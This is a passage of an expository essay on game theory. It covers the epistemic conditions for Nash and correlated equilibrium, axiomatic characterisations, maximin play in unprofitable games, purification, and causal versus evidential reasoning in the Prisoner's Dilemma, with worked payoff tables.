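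Rational players can have beliefs like these. If top and left mean swerving, the table is a correlated equilibrium of Chicken. A driver told to swerve has the same beliefs as under Aumann's device and obeys for the same reason. A driver told to go straight expects 5.25 from obeying and 5 from swerving, so also obeys. But the table cannot be a Nash equilibrium, because each player's beliefs about the other vary with their own action. Halpern and Moses (2018), in *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality*, identify this variation as the difference between the two concepts.

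Aumann qualifies this slightly, because players may have information that makes no difference to what they do. Suppose Rose, Colin and Matt each choose 0 or 1, and all of them win if the sum is odd. It is a Nash equilibrium for each to decide by tossing a fair coin. If Colin sees Rose's coin, he knows her choice, but Matt's coin still makes the sum equally likely to be odd or even. Colin has no reason to change his action, so the pattern of play is still a Nash equilibrium.

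### What two players need to know

In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995), Aumann and Brandenburger asked what players would have to know for their conjectures to form a Nash equilibrium. In the easy case, the players know one another's actions. If they are all rational, each chooses a best reply to what the others are doing, so their actions form a Nash equilibrium, even if no player knows that the others are rational.

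Aumann and Brandenburger proved that when two players are unsure of each other's actions, their conjectures about those actions form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, know that both are rational, and know each other's conjectures. To "know" something here means to give it probability 1.

In the proof, Colin's conjecture about Rose serves as a mixed strategy for Rose, and her conjecture about him serves as a mixed strategy for Colin. Any action that Colin thinks Rose might play must be a best reply to her conjecture, because he is certain of her payoffs, her conjecture and her rationality. If it weren't, he would be certain that she wouldn't play it. By the same argument, every action that Rose thinks Colin might play is a best reply to his conjecture. Each mixed strategy therefore uses only best replies to the other, which is Nash's condition for an equilibrium.

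In Bernheim's three-by-three game, Rose could rationally play top because she thought Colin would play right with probability ¾ and left with probability ¼. That was possible only because Colin didn't know her conjecture. If he had known it, he would have been sure that she would play top, and he would have played left. If Rose had known that he was sure of this, she would have expected left for certain, contrary to her conjecture.

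The theorem requires only mutual knowledge, meaning that each player knows the relevant facts. Colin must know Rose's conjecture, but she doesn't have to know that he knows it. Tan and Werlang had earlier proved the same result assuming that everything was common knowledge, and many game theorists had thought that Nash equilibrium depended on common knowledge in some way. Aumann and Brandenburger had each written that the game itself must be common knowledge, and they withdrew the claim in this paper.

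You can know what someone else thinks you will do, odd as that may seem. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a woman buying a car who knows that the salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and knows what the statistics show. She therefore knows his conjecture about her, although he may not realise it. They offer the story only to show that such knowledge is possible.

The theorem also offers less guidance on how to act than it might seem to. Aumann and Brandenburger call their approach descriptive because it concerns what players do and believe, not why they do it or whether they should. The conclusion is about conjectures and may restrict actions very little. In Matching Pennies, if each player gives the other's two actions equal probability, either action is rational for each player. Rose can work out her best actions from her conjecture about Colin alone, and learning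 that the two conjectures form an equilibrium gives her no further reason to choose one of those actions.

### What changes with a third player

With three players, Rose and Colin may have different conjectures about Matt, in which case no single mixed strategy represents what people think he will do. Matt's conjecture is also about Rose and Colin jointly, and he may think their actions are correlated. Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem for three or more players therefore has stronger conditions. *Suppose the players have a common prior, the payoffs and the players' rationality are mutually known, and the conjectures are common knowledge. Then everyone has the same conjecture about each player, and these shared conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.*

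The proof works by showing that the players' actions must be independent. The argument is restricted to the states of the world in which the players hold the given conjectures and this is common knowledge. Matt's conjecture about Rose and Colin is the same in all of these states, whatever he does, so under the common prior his action carries no information about their pair of actions. Likewise, neither Rose's action nor Colin's carries any information about the other two players' actions.

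When each player's action is independent of all the others' taken together, the joint distribution is a product distribution. Independence between each pair of players would not be enough, as the example of Ann, Bob and Carol showed. Colin's and Matt's conjectures about Rose must then both equal the probabilities of her actions in this distribution, so they agree. The same holds for the conjectures about Colin and about Matt. The rest of the proof is the same as with two players. Any action that somebody thinks Rose might play must be a best reply to her conjecture about Colin and Matt, which is now the product of the mixed strategies attributed to them.

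In the correlated equilibrium of Aumann's three-player game, everybody knows Matt's conjecture, but Matt doesn't know Rose's, because she is certain of left when she plays top and of right when she plays bottom. So the conjectures are not common knowledge, and the theorem does not apply.

Aumann and Brandenburger also show that the conditions are needed. In one example, Rose and Colin play Matching Pennies, with 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. Matt chooses between a safe payoff of 2 and a gamble that pays him 3 if the pennies match and 0 if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, Rose and Colin each choose heads or tails independently with equal probability. The gamble then has an expected payoff of 1.5, so Matt takes the safe payoff.

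Now suppose Matt assigns probability ⅜ to two heads, ⅜ to two tails, and ⅛ to each of the two mismatches. He still thinks each penny is equally likely to show heads or tails, but he thinks they will match with probability ¾. He gambles, because ¾ × 3 = 2.25 is more than 2. Rose and Colin expect him to gamble, and each thinks the other's penny is fair. The payoffs, conjectures and rationality of all three can be common knowledge, and everyone agrees about each individual player. But the conjectures are not a Nash equilibrium, because Matt should not gamble on two independent fair pennies. The missing condition is a common prior. Rose thinks the chance of a match is ½, Matt thinks it is ¾, and they know that they disagree.

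In another version of the example, the players have a common prior, but the conjectures are only mutually known. Matt has some information about whether the pennies match, and Rose and Colin know what he believes as a result. He gambles again, and the conjectures again fail to form a Nash equilibrium. Aumann and Brandenburger can extend the example so that everyone knows the conjectures, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on for any finite number of layers, yet the conjectures can still fail to form an equilibrium.

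### Weaker conditions

Later papers assume less. Barelli (2009), in *Consistency of beliefs and epistemic conditions for Nash and correlated equilibria*, replaced the common prior with a weaker condition called action-consistency and also relaxed the common knowledge requirements. Tsakas (2016), in *Correlated-belief equilibrium*, explains the condition in terms of bets. A common prior rules out every bet from which all the players would expect to gain, including bets about their beliefs, which may be impossible to settle because a player could lie. Action-consistency rules out such bets only when they depend on the players' actions. It would still rule out Matt's gamble, because Rose and Matt could bet on whether the pennies match and settle the bet by looking at them.

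Tsakas then weakens the condition further, so that it rules out only bets on a single player's action. Rose and Matt could not agree on such a bet, since they both think each penny is fair. The players may then end up in what Tsakas calls a correlated-belief equilibrium, in which everyone is right about each opponent separately but may wrongly think the opponents' actions are connected. Matt's gamble on two independent pennies is an example. With two players, a correlated-belief equilibrium is always a Nash equilibrium, because each player has just one opponent.

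Bach and Tsakas (2014), in *Pairwise epistemic conditions for Nash equilibrium*, instead impose conditions only on certain pairs of players. The working paper *Pairwise interactive knowledge and Nash equilibrium* requires common knowledge of conjectures and mutual knowledge of rationality only within pairs. These conditions do not imply that all the players believe one another to be rational.

Aumann and Brandenburger regard it as a tautology that players know their own beliefs. *Agreement and Equilibrium with Minimal Introspection* disputes this, pointing out that most people don't know the exact odds at which they would bet on an election. The paper extends Bach and Tsakas's result to some players who are unsure of their own probabilities, but also shows that standard results based on a common prior can fail if players lack this self-knowledge. This is a problem for applying the theorems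 to real people, who may not have precise conjectures for others to know.

### Does acting separately make beliefs independent?

A Nash equilibrium with three or more players requires each of them to treat the others' actions as independent. Aumann argues that Matt may have reason to expect Rose and Colin to act alike, even though the players choose separately and can't affect what the others do. Suppose Rose and Colin have never met, but everyone knows that they went to the same business school, and Matt doesn't know what it teaches. He will think they are likely to make similar choices, without being able to guess which.

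Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Matt thinks the school is equally likely to be one of two types. Students from one type choose top (as Rose) or left (as Colin) 90% of the time, and students from the other do so 10% of the time. If Matt knew the type, he would treat Rose's and Colin's choices as independent. Since he doesn't, he gives "top, left" a probability of ½ × 0.81 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.41, and "bottom, right" the same. Both are more than ⅓, so in Nau and McCardle's version of the game he should play middle. No conjecture that treats the two choices as independent could justify that.

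Nau and McCardle make the same general point by citing de Finetti's work on events that are physically unrelated but not independent in someone's beliefs. Tosses of a coin with an unknown bias are a standard example. No toss influences another, but each head is evidence that the coin favours heads.

Bernheim and Pearce, by contrast, built independence into their original definition of rationalizable actions. According to Nau and McCardle, this emphasis relies on players being free to vary their own actions whatever their opponents are doing. They object that players may not want to use this freedom and will usually have had a chance to communicate, since otherwise they could never have reached common knowledge of the game and of each other's rationality.

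The objection about communication is not entirely convincing, because three strangers could learn the rules from a public announcement without talking to each other. But the business-school example doesn't need any communication, and it directly answers the argument from freedom. Rose's freedom means that her choice doesn't cause Colin's. Matt's conjecture, however, depends on what he would learn about one choice from the other, and Aumann seems clearly right about that.

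Independence is more reasonable if Matt has watched many rounds of play and seen which actions occur together. Tsakas describes players who learn how often each opponent takes each action but not whether the opponents' actions are related, so their information is compatible with both independent and correlated conjectures.

Aumann and Brandenburger call independence dubious as an assumption, but not necessarily as a conclusion. Assuming it would make their theorem much easier, they note. If each player's conjectures about the others are independent, and everyone agrees about each player, then mutual knowledge of the conjectures and of rationality is enough for a Nash equilibrium, without a common prior. Their main theorem instead derives independence from common knowledge of the conjectures. Someone advising Matt would therefore need to know a great deal about what the players believe, not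 just that they choose in separate rooms, before telling him to treat the others as independent.

### Nash equilibrium from axioms

Brandl and Brandt (2023), in *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium*, defend the concept without modelling anybody's beliefs. They consider solution concepts, rules that assign to every game a non-empty set of mixed-strategy profiles, and ask which rules treat different games coherently. They prove that Nash equilibrium is the only one that satisfies three axioms:

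- **Consequentialism.** If two of a player's actions always have the same payoffs for everyone, the player may divide probability between them in any way, and deleting one of them changes nothing else.
- **Consistency.** If a profile is a solution of two games with the same actions, it is also a solution when a coin toss decides which game is played and the players must choose before the toss.
- **Rationality.** If one action is strictly better than all of a player's others, whatever everyone else does, the player gives it positive probability.

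The argument relies heavily on consistency. Nash equilibrium satisfies it because if Rose's strategy is a best reply to Colin's in both games, it is also a best reply when her payoffs are an average of those in the two games. Rationalizable actions can violate consistency, as Brandl and Brandt show with an example in which Colin's payoffs are always zero and Rose's are as follows.

| | Game 1: left | Game 1: right | Game 2: left | Game 2: right | Average: left | Average: right |
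|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Bottom** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Rose can justify bottom in game 1 if she expects left, and in game 2 if she expects right, but she cannot justify it in the average game, whatever she expects.

To prove the theorem, Brandl and Brandt suppose that a solution concept satisfies the axioms but lets a player neglect a better reply. By copying actions and averaging games, they construct a new game in which the neglected action is better than all the player's other actions, whatever anyone else does. Consequentialism and consistency imply that the player still gives it probability zero, which violates rationality. So every solution must be a Nash equilibrium. To show that every Nash equilibrium is a solution, they write the game as an average of games in which that equilibrium is the only one, apart from differences between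 duplicate actions. Each of these games must have a solution, which can only be that equilibrium, so consistency makes it a solution of the original game.

The rationality axiom is very weak and doesn't mention expected payoffs. But the framework assumes from the start that a solution is a list of separate mixed strategies, one for each player, which excludes correlated equilibrium before any axiom is applied. Anyone who thinks that Matt may rationally expect the others to match will object to this assumption, whatever they think of the axioms.

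Consistency also assumes that the players respond to one fixed profile. Brandl and Brandt explain that rationalizability violates consistency because the profile need not be common knowledge, so Rose can justify her action with a false belief about what Colin is doing. They add that common knowledge of the profile and of rationality would already imply a Nash equilibrium. The axioms are therefore unlikely to persuade someone who doubts Nash equilibrium because Rose may not know Colin's strategy.

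The axioms also don't help players choose between equilibria. A rule that selected only some of a game's Nash equilibria would violate at least one axiom or leave some games without a solution. In the stag hunt, the axioms require a rule to select all three equilibria, including the one in which both hunters toss coins. Brandl and Brandt leave open whether a similar theorem holds for correlated equilibrium. They expect Nash equilibrium to satisfy many reasonable versions of the axioms for correlated play, so singling out correlated equilibrium might take further axioms.

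## A game with a safe alternative: why play the equilibrium mixture?

Even if Rose is certain that Colin will play his part of a game's only equilibrium, she may have no reason to play hers. This two-by-two game makes the difficulty easy to see:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 6 | 4, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 6, 0 | 0, 4 |

Rose wants to play bottom if Colin plays left and top if he plays right. Colin wants to play left if she plays top and right if she plays bottom, so no pair of definite actions is an equilibrium. If Colin plays left with probability *q*, top gives Rose 2q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 2q and bottom gives her 6q. These are equal only when q = ½. If Rose plays top with probability *p*, left gives Colin 6p and right gives him 4 − 2p, which are equal only when p = ½. So in the only Nash equilibrium, each player tosses a fair coin and has an expected payoff of 3. The obedience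 conditions form a cycle, as in Matching Pennies, so this is also the only correlated equilibrium.

Suppose Rose instead plays top with probability ¾. If Colin plays left, she expects ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 6 = 3. If he plays right, she expects ¾ × 4 + ¼ × 0 = 3. Colin can also guarantee himself an expected payoff of 3 by playing left with probability ¼. These are the players' maximin strategies, which maximize the expected payoff each can guarantee. The fair coin guarantees Rose only 2, her expected payoff if Colin plays right.

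Harsanyi called games like this "unprofitable" because equilibrium gives the players no more than they could guarantee themselves. He discussed them in 1966 and in a 1977 book. *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle* (Aumann and Maschler, 1972) gives an example with different payoffs. *Maximin equilibrium* (Ismail, 2014) uses a game strategically equivalent to Aumann and Maschler's, in which the row player's equilibrium probabilities are ¾ and ¼.

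A mediator could toss two coins and privately recommend an action to each player. If Rose hears "top" and considers bottom, her obedience sum is ¼ × (2 − 6) + ¼ × (4 − 0) = 0. The other three sums are also zero, so neither player gains or loses by disobeying. But in Chicken, a driver who ignores Aumann's one-third device loses half a point after "swerve" and a full point after "straight". The mediator can't use a device like that here, because the coin tosses produce this game's only correlated equilibrium.

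### Keeping the other player indifferent

The usual explanation of a player's equilibrium odds is that they give the other player no reason to prefer one move over another. If Colin expected Rose to play top more than half the time, he would always play left. Shachat and Swarthout (2008), in *How do people play against Nash opponents*, point out that a player's equilibrium odds therefore depend on the opponent's payoffs, not their own.

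Suppose Rose's payoff when she plays bottom and Colin plays left rises from 6 to 10. Bottom is now more attractive to her, but in equilibrium she still plays it half the time, because Colin's payoffs have not changed. Colin now adjusts by playing left with probability ⅓, which makes Rose's two actions equally good again.

This explains where the odds come from, but it doesn't give Rose a reason to use them. She and Colin choose without seeing each other's choices, so she can't influence him by tossing a coin. If she is confident that he will toss one, she can play top every time and expect the same payoff of 3.

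The explanation is stronger if Colin can learn Rose's odds, perhaps from a record of her past play. A fair coin protects a player against such an opponent in Matching Pennies, but not in this game. If Colin knows that Rose is tossing a fair coin, he is indifferent between left and right, and if he chooses right, she expects only 2. Playing top with probability ¾ gives her an expected 3 whatever he knows.

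Rose could do even better if she were sure Colin would respond to her odds. If she played top 51% of the time, his best reply would be left, and she would expect 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 6 = 3.96. So she should play top with probability ¾ if she is afraid of being predictable, and slightly above ½ if she can rely on being predictable, but neither is a reason to choose exactly ½.

### Small private reasons

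Harsanyi's *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs* (1973) introduced small private variations in payoffs, which can give each player a strict preference. If the variations are independent, the resulting game has equilibria in which nobody randomises, and these correspond to the mixed equilibria of the original game, a result called purification.

Suppose Rose's mood changes her payoff from top by an amount drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1, and Colin's mood does the same to his payoff from left. Rose plays top when her mood raises its payoff and bottom otherwise, and Colin follows the same rule for left and right. Each then thinks the other is equally likely to take either action. If Rose's mood adds 0.03 to top, she expects 3.03 from top and 3 from bottom, so she strictly prefers top. She is indifferent only if her mood adds exactly zero, which has probability zero.

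The moods don't need to be balanced. Suppose they always favour top and left, adding a bonus of between 0 and 0.1 to each. In equilibrium, Rose plays top only if her bonus is above about 0.051, which happens about 49.4% of the time, and Colin plays left only if his is above about 0.049, which happens about 50.6% of the time. A bonus of 0.02 isn't enough to make Rose play top, because Colin plays left slightly more often than right, which makes bottom better by about 0.05 before counting her bonus. As the possible bonuses shrink towards zero, both probabilities approach ½.

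Purification solves the indifference problem as stated, and it plausibly describes many situations in which people have small preferences that others can't see. But the strict reasons it provides can be very weak. With a bonus of 0.03, Rose prefers top only if she thinks the probability of left is below about 50.4%. A one-percentage-point change in her estimate shifts the difference between her expected payoffs by 0.08, more than twice her bonus.

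The bonus also does little to make top better than the maximin strategy. If Rose plays top with probability ¾, she expects 3 + ¾ × 0.03 = 3.0225 whatever Colin does. If she plays top for certain, she expects 3.03 when he is equally likely to play either strategy, a gain of less than 0.01, but only 2.03 when he plays left, a loss of almost a full point.

Purification also does not support advising Rose to toss a coin. Once she has a bonus of 0.03, a fair coin gives her 3.015 on average, which is less than she gets by choosing top. The probability of ½ describes what Colin should expect of someone whose mood he can't observe.

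Forges and Ray describe another kind of purification, which comes from Aumann's work on secret events. Rose could base her action on something that only she observes and that doesn't affect the payoffs, such as whether the first person she meets is wearing a hat. She would then have a definite action in every circumstance but would still be indifferent between her actions.

### Expectations instead of choices

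If mixed strategies represent beliefs, as Aumann proposes, Rose doesn't have to randomize. Equilibrium then restricts what she and Colin expect each other to do rather than what they do.

For example, Rose could believe that Colin will play left with probability 0.6. She would then expect 3.6 from bottom and 2.8 from top. As in Bernheim's game, she couldn't keep that belief if each player knew the other's beliefs and knew that the other was rational, because Colin would then expect bottom and play right.

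This is a better defence than the other two, but it makes equilibrium a standard for what players should expect, and that standard applies only to players who know a good deal about each other's beliefs or who share a prior. If Rose knows very little about Colin, it doesn't follow that she should give his two actions equal probability. In the version where she gets 10 from bottom and left, the equilibrium belief is that he will play left with probability ⅓, and she could not get that figure from ignorance alone.

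Treating mixtures as beliefs also lets her play the maximin strategy. If she thinks Colin is equally likely to play left or right, playing top with probability ¾ is as good as any other strategy. But if Colin knew she was doing this, he wouldn't be willing to play right, because left would give him 4.5 and right only 2.5.

### The case for playing safe

Harsanyi thought that rational players of unprofitable games should use their maximin strategies. According to Ismail, Aumann and Maschler did not know what to recommend, but found maximin preferable. Aumann was more definite in *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value* (1985), where he wrote of such games that "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies".

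The main argument against playing the equilibrium mixture is that a player takes a risk without raising their expected payoff. Shachat and Swarthout illustrate this with a game in which each player has a safe action that always gives 1 and a gamble that gives 2 or 0. The row player's gamble succeeds if the column player also gambles, and the column player's succeeds if the row player plays safe. In the only equilibrium, both gamble half the time and expect 1, which the safe action guarantees. If the row player gambles half the time but the column player plays safe, the row player expects only ½.

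Rose's maximin strategy is "safe" in a weaker sense. It fixes her expected payoff at 3, but she can still get 0 if her randomising selects bottom and Colin plays right. Her payoffs are utilities, so they already reflect her attitude to gambles with known odds. The maximin strategy protects her when she doesn't know the odds of Colin's choice.

The guarantee must equal the equilibrium payoff when a player uses every action in a mixed equilibrium and also has a mixture that gives the same expected payoff whatever the opponent does. Against the opponent's equilibrium strategy, each of the player's actions gives the equilibrium payoff, so this mixture does too. Because its payoff is the same against every strategy, it always gives the equilibrium payoff. Pruzhansky (2013), in *Maximin play in completely mixed strategic games*, reports that maximin strategies can match the equilibrium payoff under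 fairly general conditions in games whose equilibria use every action. In Chicken, neither driver has such a mixture. The most a driver can guarantee is 2, by swerving, compared with 4.67 in the mixed equilibrium.

A maximin player also needs to know much less, because maximin depends only on the player's own payoffs (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026, *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*). Rose can work out her odds of ¾ without knowing what Colin wants or believes.

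Hargreaves Heap and Seven also compare the two rules' expected payoffs, as opposed to their guaranteed ones. In Rose and Colin's game, someone who tosses a fair coin against a maximin player expects 2.5 in Rose's position and 3.5 in Colin's. The average is 3, which is what the maximin player gets in either position. If people are equally likely to be in either position, neither rule has an advantage.

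In some larger games, maximin players do strictly better. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that games in which both players prefer mutual maximin to every Nash equilibrium can survive small changes to the payoffs exactly when both players have at least two actions and at least one has three. Here is a simple example:

| | Share | Grab | Wreck |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share** | 5, 5 | 2, 6 | 2, −1 |
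| **Grab** | 6, 2 | 3, 3 | 0, −1 |
| **Wreck** | −1, 2 | −1, 0 | −1, −1 |

Wreck is always the worst action for the player who chooses it. If neither player wrecks, grab is always better than share, so the only equilibrium is for both to grab and get 3 each. But sharing guarantees 2 and grabbing guarantees only 0, so two maximin players both share, and they get 5 each because both are guarding against wreck, which no rational opponent would choose.

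### The case against it

If both players use their maximin strategies, each can gain by switching. When Colin plays left with probability ¼, Rose expects ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 4 = 3.5 from always playing top. When Rose plays top with probability ¾, Colin expects ¾ × 6 = 4.5 from always playing left. Therefore, if a book recommended maximin to both players and each expected the other to follow the advice, neither would want to follow it.

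A player who sticks to maximin while the other switches still gets the guaranteed payoff, but misses a chance to get more. If Rose and Colin both switch, however, they end up at top and left, where Rose gets 2, less than the 3 she gave up. She would then want to play bottom, and the cycle would start again. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (2025), in *Learning in unprofitable games*, studied learning and evolutionary processes in a class of three-by-three games and found that neither the pure maximin strategies nor the pure Nash equilibrium was a stable resting point.

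Maximin is also hard to justify for anyone who has a definite belief about the opponent. If Rose thinks Colin will play left with probability 0.3, top gives her 3.4, which is 0.4 more than the safe mixture gives. If she thinks the probability is ½, the mixture only ties with everything else. No belief makes it, the fair coin, or any other mixture strictly best. A preference for maximin must come from distrust of one's own probabilities, which a strict Bayesian would not accept as a reason.

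We can adapt a further objection from Ismail to this game by giving each player a third action, called "trick". A player who chooses trick always gets 0, and an opponent who doesn't choose it gets slightly less than 0. The old maximin strategies no longer guarantee 3, because the opponent might choose trick. The new maximin strategy is to choose trick, which guarantees 0. The fair coins remain an equilibrium, since a player who switched to trick would get 0 instead of an expected 3. Maximin doesn't seem to be a good general guide when an unattractive extra option can change its recommendation so drastically, even if it is sensible in the original game.

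Rose and Colin could both expect more than 3 if they could make a binding agreement. Suppose Colin always plays left, and Rose plays top with probability 0.6. She then expects 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 6 = 3.6, and he expects 0.6 × 6 = 3.6. But Rose would prefer to play bottom every time, which would leave Colin with nothing. Eilon (1973) argues more generally in *Further thoughts on the minimax principle* that players may be able to improve on maximin, but only with restraint and cooperation.

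### Advising one player

An adviser who speaks only to Rose should begin by asking what she expects Colin to do. She should play bottom if she thinks he is more likely to play left, and top if she thinks he is more likely to play right. If she thinks the two are equally likely, she can do whatever she likes. If she has no estimate she trusts, the adviser can show her how to guarantee an expected payoff of 3. The adviser does not tell her to toss a fair coin in any of these cases.

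The coin is special only when the adviser speaks to both players and each knows what the other has heard. It is then the only advice that neither player has a reason to reject. Even so, the adviser can't tell Rose that she would do worse by ignoring it. A small reward for obedience, or a weak disposition to follow norms, would give her a reason to comply, but that reason would not come from the payoffs in the table.

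## The Prisoner's Dilemma: what counts as a gain from deviating

Whether a player has a mediator, a norm or only their own reasoning, the arguments so far have tested for a gain from deviating in the same way, by changing one player's action and leaving everyone else's alone. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the game in which people most often dispute that test. Aumann gives it these payoffs:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
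|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 6 |
| **Defect** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Cooperating means staying silent, and defecting means testifying against the other. Rose does better by defecting whatever Colin does, by 4 if he cooperates and by 1 if he defects. The same is true for Colin, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

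It is also the only correlated equilibrium. If Rose hears "cooperate" and considers defecting, the obedience condition is

p(CC) × (2 − 6) + p(CD) × (0 − 1) ≥ 0,

where CC is mutual cooperation and CD is the cell in which only Rose cooperates. Both differences are negative, so both probabilities must be zero. The mediator can therefore never tell Rose to cooperate and, by symmetry, can never tell Colin to.

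Aumann considers a coin toss that decides which player is told to cooperate and which to defect. Each gets 3 on average, which is more than mutual cooperation gives them. But when Rose hears "cooperate", she knows that Colin will defect, so she gets 0 by obeying and 1 by disobeying. Her sum is ½ × (0 − 1) = −½. She would still gain by deviating if she had to accept or refuse before the toss, because defecting every time against an obedient Colin gives her ½ × 6 + ½ × 1 = 3.5, compared with 3 for obeying.

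We can advise Rose to defect without any theory of equilibrium. She doesn't have to share a prior with Colin, know his payoffs or think he is rational, and the fact that Nash equilibria are correlated equilibria adds nothing to the advice. Many people still reject the advice, and one of their reasons is also an objection to the obedience condition.

### What stays fixed when a player deviates

Suppose Rose and Colin are twins who think so much alike that they always make the same choice. Each thinks it equally likely that both will cooperate and that both will defect. If Rose is about to cooperate, she is sure that Colin will too. What would she gain by defecting?

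Under the obedience condition, Rose gains 6 − 2 = 4 by defecting, because the condition uses the same probabilities for Colin's action whether she obeys or not. But Rose might reason that if she defects, Colin will have defected too, so she would lose 2 − 1 = 1. The first calculation is causal, because it keeps her beliefs about Colin fixed on the grounds that her choice has no influence on his. The second is evidential, because it treats her choice as a sign of what he is doing.

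According to Frahm, Aumann's model assumes the causal answer without stating it. The model takes a player's conjecture about the others not to depend on the player's own action, and Frahm calls this assumption crucial for deriving correlated equilibrium. It fails in two of his examples. In one, Mary has to book one of two restaurants and cannot contact Joe, but she expects him to phone them to find out which she chose. In the other, two prisoners sit with a lawyer who will announce both testimonies, so each can check what the other has decided, and both stay silent. In both examples, one person's choice can affect the other's, so a causal reasoner would also take that into account. The twins are a harder case because neither twin's choice can affect the other's.

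In Aumann's model, players condition on information that includes their own choice. Aumann says a player learns about the others from "the substantive information that leads him to make this choice", rather than from the choice itself. For example, a driver in Chicken who is told to swerve learns something about the other driver from that instruction, and what they learn stays the same if they go straight instead. Including the choice in the model mainly helps players work out what the others believe about them.

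Aumann's reply is convincing when there is a separate signal. But the twins have only their own reasoning, and if Rose reasons her way to defecting, she loses her grounds for expecting Colin to cooperate. The reply explains how a causal reasoner uses information, but it doesn't give Rose a reason to be one.

### Can players predict their own choices?

Aumann's common prior gives a probability to every combination of actions, so it implies a probability that Rose herself will cooperate. The philosopher Isaac Levi thought that someone who is still deciding should not assign probabilities to their own choices, an objection he sets out in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007). His earlier paper, *Prediction, bayesian deliberation and correlated equilibrium* (1998), starts from the challenge by Kadane and Larkey that Aumann had answered.

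Suppose Rose prefers defecting, and someone offers her a bet that pays 1 if she defects. She can buy the bet and then defect, so she should be willing to pay any price up to 1. If the highest price she will pay measures her probability of defecting, she is certain that she will defect. But then she no longer regards cooperating as a real possibility, so a rule against it has nothing to exclude. Levi concludes that deliberators should not use probabilities for their own options when calculating expected payoffs. He thinks such probabilities are useless for deciding, but he does not think having them is incoherent.

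Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out SELF-Prediction?*, questions the step from bets to probabilities. Rose may be willing to buy the bet and defect, but she may not be willing to buy it if she doubts that she will then defect. Levi answers that "buy the bet and defect" is itself one of her options, and that if she controls her choice, she has no room for that doubt.

Even if Levi is right, the damage to Aumann's theorem seems limited. To choose an action, Rose needs probabilities only for Colin's actions given her information. The probability of her own action multiplies every term of her obedience condition, so she can divide it out. Colin needs a probability for her action, but he isn't the one choosing it. Levi also allows people to assign probabilities to choices they will face later, so the prior could describe what Rose thought before she began to deliberate. His objection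 rules out treating the common prior as her opinion while she deliberates. Rabinowicz doubts that most of game theory would suffer, but he doesn't know whether results that rely on a common prior over actions could hold without it.

### Ratifiable acts

Richard Jeffrey introduced a test very like the obedience condition into the theory of individual choice in 1983. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best on the supposition that you have decided to do it. H. S. Shin, among others, studied the connection with equilibrium in games, and Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gives a precise definition. Let U(b | a) be the expected payoff from doing *b*, using the probabilities for the state of the world that you would have if you learned you were going to do *a*. Then *a* is ratifiable if

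U(a | a) ≥ U(b | a) for every alternative *b*.

In a game, the state of the world is what the other players do. If the probabilities come from the mediator's distribution, multiplying both sides of the inequality by the probability of *a* gives the obedience condition.

Suppose Rose thinks Colin will make the same choice as she does with probability *r*, whichever choice she makes. If she supposes she has decided to cooperate, cooperating gives her 2*r* and defecting gives her 6*r* + (1 − *r*) = 1 + 5*r*, which is more. If she supposes she has decided to defect, defecting gives her 6(1 − *r*) + *r* = 6 − 5*r*, which is more than the 2(1 − *r*) she would get from cooperating. So defecting is the only ratifiable act, whatever the value of *r*.

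Skyrms argues that Aumann's theorem relies on ratifiability without naming it. Suppose Rose knows that she will receive some information, choose the best act in light of it, and break any ties in a particular way. She can then be sure in advance that her choice will be ratifiable, by the averaging argument we used for the hunter who heard a horn or a whistle.

This self-knowledge requires Rose to give her own cooperation probability zero before she starts, so she has no ordinary conditional probability for what Colin will do if she cooperates. Skyrms draws a similar conclusion about Newcomb's problem, in which you can take only a closed box or also take a second box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Taking both boxes is the only ratifiable act, so someone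 with this self-knowledge must already be sure of doing it.

Sometimes no act is ratifiable. This would happen in Matching Pennies if Colin could predict Rose's choice perfectly. If she supposed that she had decided on heads, she would expect him to play tails and would wish to switch. She would also wish to switch if she supposed that she had decided on tails. Tossing a coin might not help because, as Skyrms notes, such an opponent might also predict the toss.

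Jeffrey wanted ratifiability to give the causal answer in cases like Newcomb's problem without using causal concepts. Skyrms's definition doesn't achieve this, because someone applying it must first decide which facts lie outside the player's influence. Ratifiability makes the causal assumption in the obedience condition easier to see, but it doesn't give an evidential reasoner a reason to accept that assumption.

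### Choices as evidence

An evidential reasoner compares the payoff Rose would expect on learning that she had cooperated with the payoff she would expect on learning that she had defected. These are 2r and 6 − 5r, so she should cooperate if

2r > 6 − 5r, or r > 6/7.

If r is 0.9, cooperating gives her 1.8 and defecting gives her 1.5. A causal reasoner who thinks Colin will cooperate with probability *q* expects to gain 4q + (1 − q) = 1 + 3q by defecting, which is always at least 1.

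Rose's cooperation and her defection need not be equally strong evidence of what Colin will do. If Colin cooperates with probability *x* when Rose does and *y* when she defects, she should cooperate if 2*x* is greater than 1 + 5*y*. Even if she is certain that he will match her cooperation, *y* must be below 1/5, so a vague sense that the two of them are similar is not enough to justify cooperating.

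In a large group of pairs, let 90% of cooperators have a partner who cooperates and 90% of defectors have a partner who defects. Cooperators get 1.8 on average and defectors get 1.5, which seems to favour evidential reasoning. Causal decision theorists reply that cooperators do better because they tend to have cooperative partners, and that each of them would have got more by defecting against the same partner. Both comparisons are correct. The two sides disagree about which one should guide a choice, and the payoffs cannot settle that.

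### Dependency equilibria

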